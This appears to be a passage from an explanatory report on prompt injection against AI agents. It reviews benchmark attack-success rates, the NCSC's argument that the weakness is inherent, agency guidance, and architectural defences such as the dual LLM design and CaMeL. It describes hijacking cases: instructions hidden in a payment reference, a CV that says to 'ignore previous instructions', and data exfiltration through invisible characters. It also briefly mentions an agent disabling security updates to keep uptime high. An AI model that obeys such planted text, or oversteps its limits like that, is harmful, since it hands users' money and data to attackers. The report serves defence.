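Gray Swan has repeated the competition. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a new open-weight model, lists further rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. Gray Swan builds new benchmarks from these rounds, and Anthropic has published results for its own and some rivals' models. The table shows the chance that at least one of 15 hijacking attempts succeeds.

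| Model | Attacks from the first quarter of 2026 | Attacks from the first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 4.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | – | 6.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | – | 9.2% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% | – |

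The first benchmark has 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios and the newer one has 1,804 in 37. Most models from other developers scored between 24% and 53% on the newer benchmark. The security expert Bruce Schneier said of the July results that preventing prompt injection is impossible in general, but that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases (Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*).

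Opus 5's rate more than doubled between the two benchmarks. Newer attacks may not account for all of the rise, because the scenarios and test settings also changed, but the increase shows how much a score depends on which attacks the benchmark includes.

The comparison also favours models that nobody attacked in the competitions. Models that took part usually do worse on the benchmark because some of the attacks were written for them, so Anthropic leaves them out. This makes the comparison between the remaining models fairer, but their scores then measure how well attacks written for other models transfer. Attacks seldom transfer from weak models to robust ones, so a robust model should do well even if an attacker who studied it could break it.

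Anthropic's tests with Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, are closer to that situation. Shade made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. A new, stronger version succeeded in 57% of attempts against Fable 5.1 and 91% against Opus 5. It succeeded at least once in 38 scenarios against Fable 5.1 and in all 40 against Opus 5. Anthropic's filters for planted instructions cut the success rate against Fable 5.1 to 13%, but Shade still succeeded at least once in 36 scenarios.

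Part of the Fable 5.1 result comes from an older model, Opus 4.8, which answers requests that a safety filter flags as possible cybersecurity risks. All of Shade's successes in this test came from answers by Opus 4.8, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a hijacking. In the Opus 5 test, by contrast, attacks hijacked Opus 5 itself. Shade also trained on the same 40 scenarios it was tested on, whereas CAISI's red team held some tasks back, and Anthropic considers the test much easier for the attacker than real conditions. These rates measure what determined, well-informed attackers might achieve rather than what users should expect in everyday work.

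The kind of work an agent does can matter as much as the model. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reported no successful attacks in 200 attempts in a coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance that at least one of 200 attempts would succeed was 78.6%. Fable 5.1 shows the opposite pattern under Shade, which succeeded in 0.07% of attempts on computer-use tasks. Buyers would need test results for the kind of agent they plan to run, against an attacker who had adapted to that agent.

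Reflection AI's figures for open-weight models show the same gap between fixed and adaptive attacks. Reflection AI used its own software to run AgentDojo's default attack on 11 models. The attack succeeded 0% of the time against DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Kimi K3, 3.1% against Reflection's own Beam, 32.5% against OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, and 43.4% against Inkling 1T. When Gray Swan used Shade on Beam, individual attempts rarely worked, but a persistent search could still find a successful attack in most scenarios.

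All competition results so far concern models with few or none of the protections a finished product might have. In October 2026 Gray Swan and several AI companies announced a challenge with $300,000 in prizes. Reflection AI describes what appears to be the same event as a three-week competition in which participants try to hijack agents in the software customers use.

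## Why the NCSC expects the weakness to last, and what agencies advise

The NCSC first set out its doubts about prompt injection in two posts on 30 August 2023. In one, *Exercise caution when building off LLMs*, David C describes a bank whose customers can ask an AI assistant about their finances. An attacker sends a customer a transaction request with instructions hidden in the payment reference. When the customer asks whether they are spending more this month, the assistant reads the hidden instructions along with the transactions and sends the customer's money to the attacker.

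The bank was invented, but David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, said developers had already seen attempted injections. He wrote that prompt injection "may simply be an inherent issue with LLM technology" and that no surefire defence yet existed. Martin R, in *Thinking about the security of AI systems*, agreed that no failsafe measure would remove the risk, and told organisations to take care before using a language model in a high-risk system.

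David C advised treating language models like beta software, which a sensible company would not allow to make transactions for its customers. Organisations should design each system so that they could accept the worst thing the model has permission to do. Martin R suggested putting a rules-based layer on top of the model to block any damaging actions it attempts. Much of the NCSC's later advice develops these two ideas.

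### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

The NCSC gave its full reasoning on 8 December 2025 in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. David C wrote it for security staff who, in his experience, often mistook prompt injection for a version of SQL injection, which they already knew how to fix.

SQL is a language that programs use to send commands to databases. Suppose a shop's website lets customers look up their orders by surname. A carelessly written program pastes whatever the visitor types into a command, such as "find the orders where the surname is 'Smith'". A visitor who types a quotation mark and then some SQL ends the surname early, and the database runs the rest as part of the command. The visitor may then be able to read or change every order in the database.

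Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection. The program sends the command with a placeholder for the surname, and the database works out which operations to perform. The program sends the surname separately, and the database only compares it with the names it has stored, so any SQL a visitor types there won't run. This also works against attacks nobody has thought of yet, because the database handles commands and values differently.

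A language model handles all text by taking a sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words) and predicting the next token. Everything in the prompt is part of that sequence, whoever wrote it.

David C's example is a recruitment system that asks a model to score CVs against the requirements. A candidate includes hidden text telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview. The developer can put the CV between tags and tell the model to treat everything inside them as data. But the tags and the warning are more tokens, which influence the prediction in the same way as the candidate's text, so they can make the attack harder without ruling it out. David C makes the same point about training a model to prioritize real instructions and about detecting attacks, since both try to add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that doesn't have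 one.

NIST's taxonomy also compares prompt injection with SQL injection, and NIST and the NCSC agree on what the attacks have in common. David C objects that the comparison leads people to expect a similar fix.

David C prefers to call a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". Developers can usually repair an ordinary confused deputy, for example by making the program check whether the person behind a request has the right to make it. But a language model can't reliably tell whose request it is following, so organisations have to manage the risk that remains after all protections are in place. If a system can't tolerate that risk, he says, it may not be a good use for a language model.

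He also fears that the history of SQL injection will repeat itself. Those attacks peaked around 2010, after SQL had become a core part of many websites that developers had mostly left unprotected. Developers adopted better habits only after a decade of breaches, even though they could fix the flaw completely.

### What the argument proves

David C concludes, more cautiously than his title suggests, that there is "a good chance" prompt injection will never be properly mitigated in the way SQL injection can be. His argument shows that current models offer no guarantee against prompt injection, but not how often attacks will succeed. A model without a built-in boundary between instructions and data might still learn to ignore planted instructions almost every time, and falling success rates in public competitions suggest that training helps a great deal.

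Better models don't refute the NCSC's view that the weakness will last, because a model is still vulnerable even if attacks on it rarely succeed. The view is also hard to test, since no number of failed attacks could prove that every future attack will fail. An organisation deciding whether to use an agent needs to know how often attacks succeed, as well as whether that rate could ever be zero.

However, a low success rate is less reassuring when attackers can try repeatedly, as CAISI's tests showed. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, expect improvements in models and detectors to remain "heuristic", meaning they often work but guarantee nothing. They point to image recognition, where researchers have tried for over a decade to stop attackers from fooling models with subtly altered pictures and have not solved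 the problem. The comparison is suggestive, though language models may turn out differently. The NCSC's argument also wouldn't apply to a new kind of model that processed instructions and data separately.

### Securing the system around the model

A company can make an agent safer without fixing the weakness in the model. David C wants designers to rely more on deterministic safeguards, which are ordinary software rules that give the same result whatever the model outputs. He recommends that when a model reads something, its privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote it, a rule that came out of an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista.

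In the inbox example, a stranger can send the user an email but can't search the user's files or send mail from the user's account. Once the agent has read the stranger's message, it should not be able to do those things either. Applied strictly, this rule would also stop the agent from going on to the next message, because the stranger has no right to read the user's other emails. To summarise the inbox, the system would need to keep the stranger's text away from the part that has those privileges.

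Several designs do this. David C cites Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich, whose 2025 system is called CaMeL, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, who describe six designs. Five of them are relevant to hijacking:

| Design | How it works | What planted text can still do | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing, because the model doesn't read it | The agent can only do what is on the list |
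| Plan then execute | The model fixes its sequence of actions before reading outside data | Change the details of an action, such as the text of an email | The agent can't choose its next step from what it finds |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get its own document wrongly sorted | The task must split into separate documents |
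| Dual LLM | One model has tools but never reads outside text; another reads it but has no tools | Corrupt the second model's output | The first model must plan without seeing the text |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program, which then runs on the outside data | Change the content that the program handles | The program must allow for every case in advance |

CaMeL is an example of the last design. The sixth, context minimisation, removes the user's words before the model writes its answer, which mainly protects against malicious users.

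In the dual LLM design, the model with the tools receives the request for a summary and passes the emails to the second model without reading them. The second model may follow the stranger's paragraph, but it has no tool for searching files or sending mail. Ordinary software then shows the second model's summary to the user. The contracts are safe, although the attacker could still make the summary leave out an urgent message.

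The protection is weaker when a task combines outside text with private information. Suppose a user asks an assistant to answer an email using facts from other recent emails, and the assistant commits in advance to searching the mailbox, drafting a reply and sending it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that hidden text in the email could still make the assistant search for extra sensitive information and encode it in the reply using invisible characters. The assistant would still be following its plan. Similarly, an agent that can only find and move files could move confidential ones to a public network drive.

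For this reason they doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees while such agents depend on the current kind of language model. They think it more productive to ask which restricted agents would still be useful. Email and calendar assistants probably would be, because their choice of actions should seldom depend on what a stranger has written.

In some tasks, the right action depends on what the agent reads. If a user tells an agent to do whatever the accountant's latest email asks, the agent has to take instructions from an email. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of published defences, found that most could not support tasks of this kind. Of the 41 defences, 33 also needed extra computation.

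A partial version of a good design may give little protection. *INFUSE* (2026) tested two system-level controls on agents that run commands on a computer, and neither measurably reduced successful attacks. One of them, Progent, also cut the agents' success at their proper tasks by 64% to 75% on three of the four models measured. The other used CaMeL's principle of basing permissions on the user's request but left out the separate model that reads untrusted text, so its result is only weak evidence about the full system. Training a model to resist injection did help, which is evidence against assuming that controls outside the model always work better than training.

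### The Five Eyes guide

On 1 May 2026 ASD's ACSC and its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance published their joint guide to agentic AI. It treats prompt injection as one danger among many, and sorts the risks of agents into five categories:

- **Privilege:** an agent has more access than it needs, or an attacker steals its identity.
- **Design and configuration:** the system is badly set up, for instance by checking permissions only when it starts.
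- **Behaviour:** an agent pursues its goal in a harmful way, or an attacker manipulates it. An agent told to maximise a server's uptime might turn off security updates to avoid restarts.
- **Structural:** errors or attacks spread through connected agents and tools.
- **Accountability:** nobody can work out which part of the system caused an action, or who is responsible for it.

In the privilege scenario, an agent approves purchases and deals with suppliers. To avoid delays, its owner gives it broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and never reviews that access. Other agents come to trust its output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, and can then change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent performed every action. Instructions planted in a supplier's invoice could also exploit this excessive access.

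ASD's ACSC and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them unrestricted access. They also suggest asking whether a repetitive process needs an agent or could be dropped. But they observe that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, where few tasks are obviously low-risk. Their guide also describes controls for high-stakes actions, such as requiring approval from a person as well as several agents, so the agencies seem to expect some organisations to go further than they advise.

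Problems with testing help explain their caution. The agencies say the results of existing evaluations can change with the scenario or with small differences in wording, and only partly reflect real conditions. They conclude that these problems make reliable validation of an agent's security "nearly impossible". If so, an organisation can't use a good test score to justify giving an agent a dangerous job, and has to limit what the agent could do in case the score is wrong.

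The agencies also recommend filters that detect prompt injection. In December 2025 David C had warned against blocking known phrases, since an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways, and against any product that claims to "stop" the attack. His warning is compatible with the joint guide, which the NCSC co-wrote, because the guide presents input controls as a partial defence and tells organisations not to rely on any single layer. But the guide doesn't rank its more than one hundred recommendations by importance, so a company could still make the mistake David C wanted to prevent by buying a filter and leaving the agent with access to its bank account.

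The agencies say that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval. But Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded reviewers may approve unsafe actions, and that even a careful reviewer could miss data hidden in invisible characters. Asking for approval only before the few actions that could do serious harm would at least reduce the overload.

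### The NCSC's advice in 2026

The NCSC's *Thinking carefully before adopting agentic AI* (2026) followed on 15 May. In the text, which New Business reposted, the NCSC summarises the joint guide and tells organisations to start with small, tightly limited pilots. It says they should decide beforehand who owns the agent, who approves its access and who can stop it.

The NCSC adds that an agent is not ready for use if its owner can't understand, monitor or contain its actions. The first condition is more workable if it means the owner must be able to follow what the agent did and which information it used. Read literally, it would rule out nearly every agent, because the NCSC describes the workings of frontier AI in the same post as notoriously difficult to interpret. Containment is more useful against hijacking, since it doesn't require anyone to predict how the model will respond to a malicious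 email.

On 20 August the NCSC published interim advice for organisations building environments for highly autonomous agents, though hijacking did not prompt it. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the advice came after several incidents in which AI models took unsanctioned or unintended actions. ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, notes that it followed a UK AISI report on one incident.

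Many of the controls are nevertheless the same. Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that the NCSC wants every agent to run in a sandbox, an environment that limits which files, programs and networks the agent can reach. Network access should be off by default where possible, with exceptions for approved connections. Each agent should have its own identity and only the permissions its task requires. Its credentials should expire quickly, and a separate program can add them to requests so that the agent never sees them. Organisations should keep logs that nobody can alter, and be able to halt an agent immediately by cutting its connections to the network and the model.

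These controls work outside the model, so they can block a forbidden action whether an attacker prompted it or the agent chose it on its own, but they don't protect equally well against both problems. A sandbox can keep an agent out of systems it was never meant to use, but a hijacked email assistant can do damage with the email tool it is supposed to have. The NCSC also suggests repeating important instructions during long tasks in case the agent loses track of them. That may help, but it is a weak defence against text written to override those instructions, and the NCSC itself warns against relying on prompts alone.

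Monitoring is useful in both cases. David C expects attackers to need several attempts to perfect an injection, so failed tool calls could reveal an attack before it succeeds. An attacker who has practised on a similar agent elsewhere would give less warning.

The NCSC calls the August advice interim because it is working with partners on formal guidance to replace it. It does not appear to have published that guidance by early December 2026.

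### Standards and the cost of caution

NIST is also still working towards firmer advice. CAISI sought evidence through a request for information, and NIST has an AI Agent Standards Initiative. The NCSC already refers organisations to a European standard, ETSI EN 304 223, which sets baseline security requirements for AI systems, including agents. Buyers can demand that suppliers meet such a standard, but to check how well a product resists hijacking, they would still need the reliable tests that the Five Eyes agencies say are missing.

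The America First Policy Institute, a US think tank, complains that security fears are slowing the government's adoption of AI. An agent that can't read contracts or send messages does save its user less time, and a rule limiting agents to low-risk work excludes some of the jobs where they would be most valuable. The Five Eyes agencies openly accept this trade-off and tell organisations to put resilience and containment ahead of efficiency for now.

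Nobody can yet say whether that is the right balance, because there are no reliable figures for how often hijacking happens or how much harm it does. But the complaint is a better argument against a blanket limit to low-risk tasks than against the NCSC's design advice. An assistant that separates reading strangers' emails from sending messages can still summarise an inbox, and a department could adopt it now without waiting for a fix for prompt injection.
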